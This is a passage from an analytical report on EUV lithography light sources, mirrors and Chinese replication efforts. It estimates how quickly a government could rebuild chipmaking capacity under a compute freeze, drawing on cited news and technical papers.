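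The beam then has to travel through up to 30 metres of pipe and focus on a target much smaller than a millimetre. Light takes about a tenth of a microsecond to cover that distance, and in that time a droplet moves 7 microns, more than a quarter of its width, so the laser has to fire slightly early.

### The new laser of October 2025

TRUMPF (2025) announced on 24 October 2025 that its completely redesigned laser had produced its first light in a test. The new model has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tonnes. The company said the new model uses less energy, and planned to start series production and make the first deliveries to ASML in 2026.

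It is less clear whether ASML has received one. Frontier | Winston wrote in September 2026 that the laser had gone into series production that year, but gave no delivery date. 聯合新聞網's *ASML關鍵元件供應商TRUMPF：High-NA EUV最慢3年將成為主流* reports that Trumpf managers spoke to Taiwanese reporters in July 2026 about raising the output of High-NA sources with ASML, but it does not mention a delivery of the new laser. So the production start rests on one secondary source, and the first delivery is still only planned.

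The parts count is poor evidence of how hard the laser is to copy, because it depends on what counts as a part. Frontier | Winston gives 450,000 parts for the existing laser too, which weighs about half as much, while VerWey counts only 100,000 parts in an entire scanner.

Trumpf takes about ten weeks to assemble one of its current lasers, and each scanner needs one. If ASML builds about 65 Low-NA scanners in 2026, Trumpf would have roughly a dozen lasers in assembly at any time. The company also told the Taiwanese reporters that it builds capacity to meet demand and could add production lines and buildings. That makes it less constrained than Zeiss, whose capacity limits ASML's output.

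### Keeping tin off the collector

Cymer, now ASML's San Diego operation, is responsible for the rest of the source. It has to make the droplets, time the laser, maintain the vacuum in VDL's vessel and protect the collector.

A 25-micron droplet weighs about 57 billionths of a gram. At 60,000 droplets a second, a source running continuously uses nearly 300 grams of tin a day, and most of it flies around within a metre of the collector. The collector is about 66 centimetres wide, and covering it with a film of tin one nanometre thick would take about 2.5 milligrams, which the source uses in less than a second. Even a film this thin would absorb more than a tenth of the light, since the light passes through it twice.

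Almost all the tin must therefore go somewhere else. The pre-pulse helps because a disc of tin turns to plasma more completely than a ball and leaves fewer splashes. heise online's *EUV Lithography* lists splashes as one reason EUV took years to be ready for series production.

Low-pressure hydrogen in the vessel protects the collector mirror from much of the remaining tin and absorbs little EUV light. A steady flow of the gas pushes tin away from the mirror. The gas also slows the fast tin ions from the plasma, which would otherwise knock atoms out of the mirror. Some of the hydrogen molecules split into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form a gas called stannane, and pumps remove it. Stannane can break down on a warm surface and leave the tin behind, so the temperatures in the vessel also need to be controlled. There must be enough hydrogen to keep tin off the mirror,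 but not so much that it absorbs too much of the EUV light.

The collector still wears out because some tin stays on it and some ions reach its coating, which lowers its reflectivity. At 60,000 droplets a second, a source fires 1.9 trillion times in a year of continuous use. If a factory can accept losing a fifth of the collector's reflectivity in that time, each billion droplets, or just under five hours of use, can reduce it by only about 0.01 percent. Someone testing a new source for a day would therefore struggle to tell whether its collector would last a month or a year.

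Laboratory demonstrations are weak evidence of how close a newcomer is to a factory source. A laboratory can reach high power for a few minutes with a clean mirror, but a factory needs that power for months. Testing whether a new combination of hydrogen flow, temperature and laser pulses works also takes months.

A control system uses sensors to detect each droplet as it approaches and to time the laser shot. Other sensors measure the EUV light from each shot, so that the system can adjust the next ones and give every part of the wafer the same dose. If the laser fires 0.1 microseconds late, the droplet has moved by more than a quarter of its width, so the shot hits less of the tin and more of the tin ends up as debris.

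### From a megawatt to nine watts

The newest commercial sources each use about one megawatt of electricity, according to Frontier | Winston. The laser delivers 40 kilowatts. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives current EUV power as 600 watts.

The conversion efficiency is less certain. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) gives "a few percent", and engineers usually put it at 5 or 6 percent for carbon dioxide sources. The other figures allow a rough check. At 70 percent reflectivity, at least 860 watts must strike the collector for 600 watts to leave it. That is 2.1 percent of 40 kilowatts, and the true figure must be higher, because the collector misses some of the light and the hydrogen absorbs some. With a conversion efficiency of 5 percent, the budget looks like this:

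| Stage | Power | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 1,000,000 W | |
| Infrared light from the laser | 40,000 W | 4% |
| Useful EUV light from the tin | 2,000 W | 5% |
| EUV light leaving the source | 600 W | 30% |
| EUV light reaching the wafer | at most 8.6 W | 1.4% |

Less than a hundred-thousandth of the electricity reaches the wafer as light. The drop from 2,000 to 600 watts has several causes. The collector misses some of the light, reflects less where light strikes it at an angle, and has to keep the laser's infrared light out of the scanner. The laser's rated power may also be higher than the power that hits the tin, in which case the tin converts more than 5 percent of the light that reaches it.

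*Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) identifies two efficiencies most worth improving: the laser's use of electricity and the tin's conversion of laser light. A more efficient laser saves a chipmaker money, while better conversion produces more EUV light from the same laser. Most of the recent gains came from better conversion. Since 2018, the power of Trumpf's laser has risen by a third, from 30 to 40 kilowatts, while the source's EUV power has risen by 140 percent, from 250 to 600 watts. The ratio of EUV power to laser power went from 0.8 to 1.5 percent.

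### How much power is enough?

A commercial chipmaker needs a source that produces about 250 watts of EUV light, the level at which volume production began. That power allowed 125 wafers an hour, and Trumpf calls anything slower commercially unfeasible, according to Frontier | Winston.

A government trying to escape a compute freeze might accept a much weaker light source. Suppose someone built a scanner equal to ASML's 2018 model except that its source produced only 50 watts. Each exposure would take up to five times as long, so the scanner would process at least 25 wafers an hour, or 600 a day. A wafer of chips with 20 EUV layers needs 20 passes, so one scanner could finish 30 wafers a day. About 60 large AI chips fit on a wafer, so that is 1,800 chips a day. If half of them fail and the scanner is idle half the time, that leaves 450 good chips a day, or about 160,000 a year.

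The 20 layers and the two halves are invented, but the result doesn't depend closely on them. A scanner with a poor source would lose money competing with ASML's machines, but it would still make enough AI chips to matter. Estimates of how long it would take to replicate the source should therefore count the time to reach perhaps 50 watts that a factory can rely on, not ASML's present 600.

Five scanners with 50-watt sources would match the output of one with a 250-watt source, but they would need five sets of mirrors. Using weaker sources therefore requires more optics, which are slower to make.

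### The long road to 250 watts

The history of source power is the best evidence of how hard the source is to build, because the dates don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. ASML gives most of these figures:

| Year | EUV power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 W | first prototype scanner |
| 2018 | 250 W | volume production |
| 2022 | 500 W | prototype source |
| 2025 | 1,000 W | demonstration in San Diego |
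| 2026 | 600 W | current commercial sources |

At 1 watt, a scanner would have needed up to two hours to process a wafer that takes half a minute at 250 watts. In the years that followed, source makers repeatedly promised more power than they delivered. According to VerWey, in 2013 ASML shipped the first scanners it called production-ready, but the first devices with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019. ASML was selling scanners and owned Cymer five years before it had a light source strong enough for volume production.

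By 2012, Trumpf's laser was nearly powerful enough. Electro Optics' *Trumpf pulsed CO2 laser enables 13.5nm EUV lithography* reports that Trumpf had supplied systems with 20 kilowatts of average power since spring 2012. Laser Focus World gives just over 20 kilowatts as the requirement for 200 watts of EUV light, the industry's target at the time. The companies still needed about six more years to work on shorter pulses, flatter droplets, isolation from reflected light and cleaner collectors. A copier who built a strong carbon dioxide laser would still have to do all of that work.

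On the other hand, a copier would know what to work on. ASML lists flattening the droplet and blocking the feedback between plasma and laser among the insights that raised the power, and both are now public. The power rose from 1 watt to 250 in eight years, an average of one doubling a year, and the companies involved could not count on success. When Cymer first asked Trumpf for the laser in 2005, Peter Leibinger, who ran Trumpf's laser business, gave it a 5 percent chance of commercial success, according to Frontier | Winston. A newcomer with good engineers could go faster, but it would still have to find the unpublished settings and test them over months of running time.

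Progress has slowed since, with commercial power little more than doubling in the next eight years, from 250 to 600 watts. Much of the next increase should come from firing the laser at more droplets per second. ASML's 1,000-watt demonstration used 100,000 droplets a second, compared with 60,000 for a 600-watt source. Both produce 10 millijoules of EUV light per droplet, so the extra power came from the additional droplets.

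Hitting droplets at that rate required a new sequence of pulses. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, one pulse flattens the droplet, a second thins it out, and the carbon dioxide laser then delivers the main pulse. The first two pulses have a wavelength of about one micron, so they don't come from the carbon dioxide amplifiers, which amplify only one pulse per droplet.

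Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, told Reuters that the 1,000-watt result was "not a parlour trick" and that the system met the same requirements as a customer's machine. An ASML spokesperson was more cautious, telling heise online that it was a research milestone, not a commercial one. The scanner also has to withstand the extra light and move its masks faster. ASML expects 330 wafers an hour by 2030, compared with 220 now. A table in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists a 330-wafer scanner for 2032 or 2033, so the 2030 date may slip or refer to an upgrade.

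van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, expects scanners to reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour eventually and no longer sees source power as the limit. Source upgrades on that scale would loosen a freeze that covered only scanner sales, but ASML told heise online that it could not yet confirm whether the new sources will fit existing machines.

### General laser skill and EUV-only skill

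Kuo (2026), in *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*, reports that Trumpf credits its EUV technology to more than 40 years of research and more than 20 years of work with ASML. The 40 years mostly reflect Trumpf's general laser experience, since TRUMPF's *Semiconductor manufacturing* dates the start of work on the EUV drive laser to 2005. Regular deliveries began seven years after that start, and a source fit for volume production took thirteen years.

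Much of the drive laser comes from ordinary industry. Trumpf had long sold carbon dioxide lasers of several kilowatts for cutting and welding metal, and says the drive laser builds on its continuous-beam lasers of more than ten kilowatts. It also makes radio-frequency generators, which supply the kind of power that excites the laser gas, for many other uses. Access Laser's seed lasers had other customers too, including a gravitational-wave observatory. Other companies in several countries can build powerful carbon dioxide lasers, and anyone trying to copy the drive laser could hire people who have done so.

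The parts with no use outside EUV are harder to find. Steel cutting doesn't require 50,000 identical pulses a second with megawatt peaks, or protection against reflections from exploding tin. Laser Focus World writes that Trumpf had to rethink its system completely, and Bits&Chips (2025) reports that the company had to change how it does systems engineering. The tin side has even less in common with other industries. There is no ordinary market for generators that fire 60,000 tin droplets a second or for hydrogen flows that keep tin off a mirror. ASML's teams learned this work on their own machines, and the San Diego site is one of very few places where anyone can practise it.

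According to Frontier | Winston, Trumpf had spent about €250 million on EUV by 2017, less than the price of a single advanced scanner today. Any large government could afford to spend that much. The subsidiary that makes the laser then had about 350 people, of whom about 40 worked permanently at ASML in the Netherlands. The difficulty for a newcomer is going through the years of trial and error and finding the few hundred people who have already done so.

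## How close is anyone else to making EUV optics and light sources?

Nobody outside ASML's supply chain has shown an EUV scanner that makes working chips. China has a prototype that produces EUV light, and groups in China, Japan and the United States are developing new light sources and lasers. Outsiders have shown the least progress on mirrors.

News about EUV is easy to overrate because many laser laboratories can reach the first milestone, getting some EUV light out of hot tin. ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, twelve years before the first devices with EUV-made chips went on sale. Better signs of progress are the power that enters the scanner, the hours a source can run, the accuracy of the mirrors and, above all, printed wafers.

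### The prototype in Shenzhen

Most of what outsiders know about China's scanner comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. They said a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. After failing to match the size of an ASML scanner, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power. When Reuters reported on it, the machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced a working chip.

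The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Volume production would come later. Reuters wrote in July 2026 that the system remained years from production. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

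The Chinese prototype relies partly on foreign parts. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters' sources. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and they get a bonus if they succeed.

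ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so the salvaged machines were presumably DUV scanners. Those scanners have stages and sensors that may be useful, but no EUV mirrors. A team can build a prototype from auctioned parts, but it needs a steady supply to build fifty machines.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML in 2026 whether a complete EUV scanner had reached China, according to Verdict, a business news site. ASML denies shipping one, and the Commerce Department has not said whether it has evidence. A scanner would be more useful to Chinese opticians than to Chinese chipmakers, because its mirrors would give the opticians surfaces accurate enough to check their measuring instruments against, which newcomers lack.

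### Light sources that could replace Cymer's

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV source at an industrial fair without switching it on. Graduates of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company in 2024. Its source fires a laser at tin, as ASML's does. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives the company's figures, which nobody has checked independently:

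| | Langdao's prototype | ASML's current source |
|---|---|---|
| Laser power | 1,000 W | 40,000 W |
| Shots per second | up to 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Conversion efficiency | over 2% | about 5 or 6% |
| EUV power | over 15 W, probably at the plasma | 600 W at the scanner's entrance |

Two percent of 1,000 watts is 20 watts, so the 15 watts must be nearly all the useful light the tin gives off. ASML's source delivers roughly 30 percent of the useful light from its tin to the scanner. At that rate, Langdao's prototype would deliver about 4.5 watts, but the company has not shown a complete system for collecting the light. The prototype would need to deliver about eleven times as much to reach 50 watts, the level at which a government escaping a freeze could still make a meaningful number of AI chips.

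Langdao also says its source has run continuously for more than 100 hours, which Tom's Hardware calls very impressive for a source at this stage. At 20,000 shots a second, 100 hours is 7.2 billion shots. ASML's source fires that many in 33 hours with a far stronger laser, and its collector has to last for months. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China will have made "meaningful progress" once its source has enough power, is reliable and doesn't cause too much contamination. Langdao has published nothing on contamination.

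Langdao's staff said the company would need three to five years to reach commercial production, and named output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles, according to HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？*. Tom's Hardware expects the source to be suitable only for development work in that time, because Cymer needed about six years to raise its source's power from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. Langdao's investors include a fund tied to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*. Langdao therefore has a likely customer that might accept a poor machine, an advantage over an ordinary start-up.

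A second Chinese start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) in November 2026. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) describes its prototype, which differs from ASML's design in several ways. EUVIC plans to use solid-state lasers, a collector made of many small mirrors, and wider droplet nozzles that should clog less often. It protects the mirrors with flowing hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes. EUVIC's founder, Zhai Tianqi, calls the prototype China's first engineering prototype of a laser-driven source but gives no power figure. Trumpf spent dozens of times as much on the drive laser alone, so $7 million will not pay for a source fit for factory use.

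Langdao offers its prototype source for exposure tests, and EUVIC says its prototype can already help find defects in chips and develop photoresist. China also needs its own supply of EUV photoresist, so a weak source could speed up other parts of the project years before it is ready for use in a scanner.

Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of light sources, has come closer to matching Cymer than either start-up. It reached 92 watts in June 2014 with a conversion efficiency of 4.2 percent, according to Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton achieves 92W EUV light source output at 4.2 percent CE* (2014). Later that year it reached 118 watts in a ten-minute test. By then Canon and Nikon had given up on EUV scanners, and ASML, the only remaining maker, had bought Cymer, so Gigaphoton had little prospect of selling a source. The test was far from factory use, but Gigaphoton had reached nearly half the power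 that volume production required, using the same basic method as Cymer.

### Lasers that could replace Trumpf's

Most published work on a new drive laser concerns solid-state lasers. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, leads a team working on them at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. The team reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42 percent, more than half the commercial figure, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost. *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a one-micron laser on a solid piece of tin. A factory source has to hit flying droplets instead, so the result gives little information about timing or debris. *Characteristics of extreme ultraviolet emissions* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that fired two laser wavelengths at tin with an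 adjustable delay between them.

Japanese researchers have done slightly better with a two-micron laser. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency via simultaneous dual-beam 2-µm laser* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group including Utsunomiya University, the research institute RIKEN and the University of Tokyo fired 40-millijoule pulses at flat tin. A single beam converted 2.6 percent of its energy into useful EUV light, while two simultaneous 20-millijoule beams at the same peak intensity converted 3.6 percent, the highest figure so far for a two-micron laser.

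The attraction is the electricity bill. The paper puts the share of electricity that becomes laser light at 10 to 15 percent for these lasers and about 3 percent for carbon dioxide lasers, whose conversion efficiency has reached 6 to 7 percent. Multiplying the two stages gives:

- Two-micron laser: 3.6% × 10 to 15% ≈ 0.4 to 0.5% of the electricity becomes useful EUV light.
- Carbon dioxide laser: 6 to 7% × 3% ≈ 0.2%.

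A two-micron laser could produce two to three times as much EUV light from the same electricity if it worked as well on droplets at full speed, but nobody has shown that it does. Near-infrared lasers, including Lin's one-micron laser, have so far reached less than 30 percent of the conversion efficiency that theory predicts for them, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*. None of these lasers has been shown to reach the average power needed to replace Trumpf's, which is tens of kilowatts sustained for months. The Japanese pulses carried about a sixteenth of the energy that ASML's source puts into each droplet.

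### Sources that need no drive laser

A discharge source heats the tin with an electric current instead of a powerful laser. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's 2007 demonstration machines used 10-watt discharge sources. Some of ASML's pre-production scanners had them too, but the company used the laser method for volume production. Asia Times reports that two Chinese teams are working in parallel on alternative EUV sources. A discharge source would not need Trumpf's laser, but its builders would still have to keep tin off the mirrors.

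A free-electron laser makes light from a beam of electrons, without tin or a drive laser. An accelerator brings the electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of alternating magnets, which make them swerve from side to side and give off light. The light pushes the electrons into tiny bunches that radiate in step, which makes the beam very bright. xLight, a California company founded in 2021, wants to put such a machine outside a chip factory and feed several scanners from it, according to Converge Digest.

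The US government is helping to fund xLight with a $150 million award, finalised in June 2026, for a prototype at Albany, New York (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, 2026). xLight, whose chairman is the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, was also raising $350 million that month, according to Dina's *xLight EUV bet* (2026).

xLight needs ASML, or a rival that doesn't yet exist. Its prototype should connect to other companies' scanners, according to TechChannel News' *US to invest $150m in xLight for next-generation chip manufacturing*, and the company hopes for a deal with ASML, as reported by Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*. ASML seems uninterested. Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* relays a note from the bank JPMorgan saying that ASML sees no reason to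 switch, given the progress of its own source. The article expects free-electron lasers to need a decade or more to compete in real factories, where they would have to match the reliability of today's sources.

A government trying to escape a freeze would care less about cost, and China has the accelerator scientists. Researchers led from Zhangjiang Laboratory in Shanghai have designed an electron storage ring for EUV light. *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports several hundred watts in simulations of the ring. *High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* (2026) proposes a kilowatt-level beam from Shanghai's free-electron laser, but at wavelengths shorter than 13.5 nanometres, where the molybdenum-silicon coatings of today's mirrors would not work. Neither design has produced light.

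| Route | Furthest public result | Supplier it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive laser | 3.6% conversion on flat tin | Trumpf |
| New tin source | 118 W for ten minutes (Gigaphoton, 2014) | Cymer |
| Discharge source | about 10 W in 2007 | Trumpf, and most of Cymer's work |
| Free-electron laser | funding for a prototype | Trumpf and Cymer |
| Storage ring | simulation | Trumpf and Cymer |

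All of these routes would still need Zeiss's mirrors or equivalent ones. A free-electron laser would need extra mirrors to split its beam among the scanners.

### Mirrors

Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype falls short largely because the team has struggled to get optical systems like Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the machine operational by working out how to feed EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need significant refinement. In March 2025 the institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, plus grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000).

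None of this shows how accurate the Chinese mirrors are. A company seeking investors has reasons to publish the power of its light source, but a state institute on a secret project has no reason to publish its mirrors' surface errors, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that the mirrors are bad. Better evidence is that people inside the project, who had no obvious reason to play down its progress, named the optics as its weak point.

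Nikon and Canon are the most relevant precedent. Both worked on EUV optics and scanners in a Japanese government-backed association from 2002, according to VerWey. An earlier Japanese consortium reported a prototype scanner that year, and in 2007 Nikon announced that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. Canon left the race in 2009. Nikon left in 2011, by which time development had become too expensive. This experience might make Japan the country best placed to replace Zeiss, but the EUV specialists at a company returning to the work would be fifteen years older, and many would have retired.

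Japanese researchers have also proposed a scanner with only four mirrors. Today's machines have ten, by van Gerven's count. Each mirror reflects 68 percent of the light, so removing six would let through about ten times as much, and a 5-watt source could replace a 50-watt one. Van Gerven thought the design was unlikely to have much impact. The design would make the source much easier to copy, but a copier would still have to polish and measure four mirrors.

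### The engineers

Hiring experienced engineers is faster than training new ones. In 2019, China began aggressively recruiting semiconductor experts from abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources said that the Shenzhen team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who still know the technology but face fewer professional constraints. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former ASML colleagues working under aliases. The sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without such people.

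ASML has little power to stop former employees from using its secrets abroad. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce across borders. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and now works in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters.

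Huawei also tried to lure engineers from Zeiss's semiconductor division in late 2024 with up to three times their salary, according to TrendForce's *ASML's Magic Uncovered* (2025). The report does not mention anyone accepting. ASML's veterans know how to build a scanner and run a source, but the expertise in polishing and measuring EUV mirrors is at Zeiss. Lin Nan, for example, ran ASML's light source technology, and his Shanghai team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Hiring a few dozen senior people from Zeiss in Oberkochen would probably shorten the time needed to replicate the mirrors more than any number of salvaged parts would.

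### What the forecasts measure

Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor division, said in September 2026 that it was a "reasonable assumption" that China would need 15 years to develop EUV scanners, but that its progress was hard to quantify (Kyriasoglou and Engle, *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*). The same week, analysts at the bank UBS wrote that China was probably at least a decade away. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has put China 10 to 15 years behind. Beijing's target of 2028 and the project insiders' date of 2030 are much earlier.

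All of these sources have interests that could affect their timelines. Zeiss and ASML profit when customers and investors believe that nobody can copy them. A distant rival also weakens the case for tighter export rules, which both companies would rather avoid. But Rohmund argues that export controls speed up Chinese innovation, and a shorter estimate would have made that argument more alarming, so 15 years isn't simply the number that suits him best. UBS has less of a stake, although it sells its research to investors, many of whom presumably hold ASML shares. Governments set targets partly to make people work harder. Langdao, which gave a figure of three to five years, depends on investors.

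The forecasts refer to different milestones, so they disagree less than they seem to. The Chinese dates are for a first working chip from a prototype. Rohmund spoke of developing the machines, and Kwon (2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*) took this to mean both becoming self-sufficient and catching up with ASML. Catching up would take longer, since ASML keeps improving.

ASML's own history shows how far apart these milestones can be. In VerWey's account, ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and a New York college used one to make the first EUV test chips in 2008. Products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, eleven years after the test chips. Suppose that China makes its first working chips in 2030:

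- At ASML's pace, volume production would follow in 2041, which is Rohmund's 15 years.
- At twice ASML's pace, it would follow in 2035 or 2036, which is close to UBS's decade.

There are good reasons to expect a follower to develop EUV faster than the industry did. The industry lost years to doubts about the technology. VerWey describes how the US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s, improvements to DUV machines made EUV less urgent, and several researchers declared it "headed for failure" in 2005. China knows that EUV works and roughly how. As Koch told Reuters, "they aren't starting from zero". China also has an official policy that does not depend on quarterly profits.

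But ASML had help that China lacks. It could buy from the best supplier in any country, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to it in exchange for shares. China has to recreate much of that supply chain at home. Even in the older DUV technology, James reports, Chinese output is stuck at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China will probably find it even harder to make EUV scanners in useful numbers.

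The mid-2030s therefore seem a better guess for Chinese volume production than either 2028 or 2041. A government that accepted weak sources, poor mirrors and heavy losses could have some EUV-made AI chips a few years sooner. The guess could be badly wrong, because it depends on the Shenzhen project producing a first chip in 2030, and only a few people know whether the project is on course to do so.

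Of the three parts, the mirrors would probably take the longest to replicate. Nobody has proposed a way to do EUV lithography in volume without very accurate mirrors, and no outsider has publicly shown a set that comes near Zeiss's. Cymer's source probably comes second and Trumpf's drive laser third. The source has to survive months of exposure to tin, so testing it is slow, but Gigaphoton got nearly halfway to a production source more than a decade ago. Outsiders have several ways to replace the laser, and two of them would replace the source as well.

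### Do controls speed up the copying?

Rohmund was objecting to American plans to restrict older DUV machines when he said that export restrictions accelerate innovation in China. Fouquet similarly argues, according to VietTimes, that Chinese chipmakers have little reason to develop substitutes as long as they can buy from ASML. Their companies would both lose sales under tighter rules. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters.

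The argument still has some merit. A new toolmaker needs customers who will accept a machine worse than ASML's, and a ban creates them. The dates also fit, since the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018 and put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the year China started its recruitment drive. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before that, and one of Reuters' sources said the aim was to remove the United States entirely from China's supply chains. Reuters' sources also said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years.

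For EUV, much of the harm Rohmund describes has already happened. ASML has never sold China an EUV scanner, so a stricter ban on EUV parts would give Beijing hardly any new motive to build its own. But it would cut off some of the parts the Shenzhen team buys second-hand. Fouquet's argument is much stronger for DUV machines, which Chinese chipmakers still buy in large numbers.

A general compute freeze would also cut off countries that can buy EUV scanners today. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would then have a new reason to develop their own, unless their governments supported the freeze and stopped their companies from trying. Some of them would start well ahead of China. The United States has Cymer's engineers and is already funding xLight, and Japan has Gigaphoton and what remains of Nikon's and Canon's EUV work.

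Extra money would probably speed up replication of the light source more than replication of the mirrors. A government can fund a carbon dioxide laser, a solid-state laser and an accelerator at the same time, and only one of them has to work. Mirror makers don't have a similar range of approaches to try, and even Zeiss, with ASML's funding, cannot make optics as fast as ASML would like.

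## Can advanced AI chips be made without EUV?

Chipmakers can make advanced AI chips without EUV. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes them for Huawei with DUV immersion scanners, and Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and many of those SMIC makes don't work, but a freeze that stopped only EUV parts would not stop SMIC from making them.

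### One layer, printed two ways

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, but labels such as "7 nanometres" don't match any one measurement on the chip. The pitch, the distance from one wire to the next on the densest layer, is more informative. SemiAnalysis' early 2023 article *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives a pitch of 40 nanometres for TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 28 for its 5-nanometre process.

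Take a layer with a pitch of 28 nanometres, which means wires 14 nanometres wide with 14-nanometre gaps. A factory can share the wires out among several exposures. With four exposures, each one prints every fourth wire, so the pattern on each mask is four times as coarse. The Rayleigh criterion gives the k1 that each option needs, and no machine can go below 0.25:

- One DUV immersion exposure: 14 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.10, impossible
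- Two: 28 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.20, impossible
- Three: 42 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.29, possible but close to the limit
- Four: 56 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.39, comfortable
- One EUV exposure: 14 × 0.33 / 13.5 ≈ 0.34, comfortable

So the factory needs four DUV exposures, or three difficult ones, where one EUV exposure would do. The costs for this layer compare roughly as follows, if 99 percent of chips survive each round of exposure and etching (an invented figure):

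| | One EUV exposure | Four DUV immersion exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour from one scanner | about 220 | about 70 to 80 |
| Chips that survive the layer | 99% | 96% |
| Worst loss of a 14-nanometre gap to misalignment | none | about 3 nanometres |

Making a chip with DUV instead of EUV lowers yield because small losses compound over more rounds of patterning. Suppose a chip has 12 layers that each need one round with EUV or four with DUV. If 99 percent of chips survive each round, about 89 percent would survive the 12 EUV rounds and about 62 percent would survive the 48 DUV rounds.

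Splitting the wires between exposures can misalign them. A single EUV exposure prints neighbouring wires from the same mask, so the gaps between them don't depend on aligning one exposure with another. SemiAnalysis gives an alignment error of 1.5 nanometres for ASML's best immersion scanner of 2022. If two neighbouring wires each shift that far toward each other, the gap between them shrinks from 14 nanometres to 11. Chinese factories mostly run older, less accurate machines.

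Chipmakers can avoid much of the difficulty of aligning separate exposures by using self-aligned patterning. The factory prints coarse lines once, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls for every line. Repeating the process gives four walls per line. The thickness of the film sets their spacing, so the factory doesn't have to align them separately. But the method produces only long parallel lines, and the factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. It also adds many coating and etching steps, each of which can ruin a chip.

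Scanner time is less of an obstacle. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) that Chinese factories spend one and a half to two times as many scanner hours on a 7-nanometre wafer as TSMC does. Only a dozen or so of the wafer's more than 80 lithography steps need two to four exposures. Their figures imply that an immersion scanner costs $55 million to $80 million, so the three needed to match one EUV scanner on the layer discussed above would cost $165 million to $240 million. That is within the $150 million to $400 million they give for a single EUV scanner. The lost chips and the extra coating and etching are therefore probably the larger expense.

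### What SMIC and Huawei make

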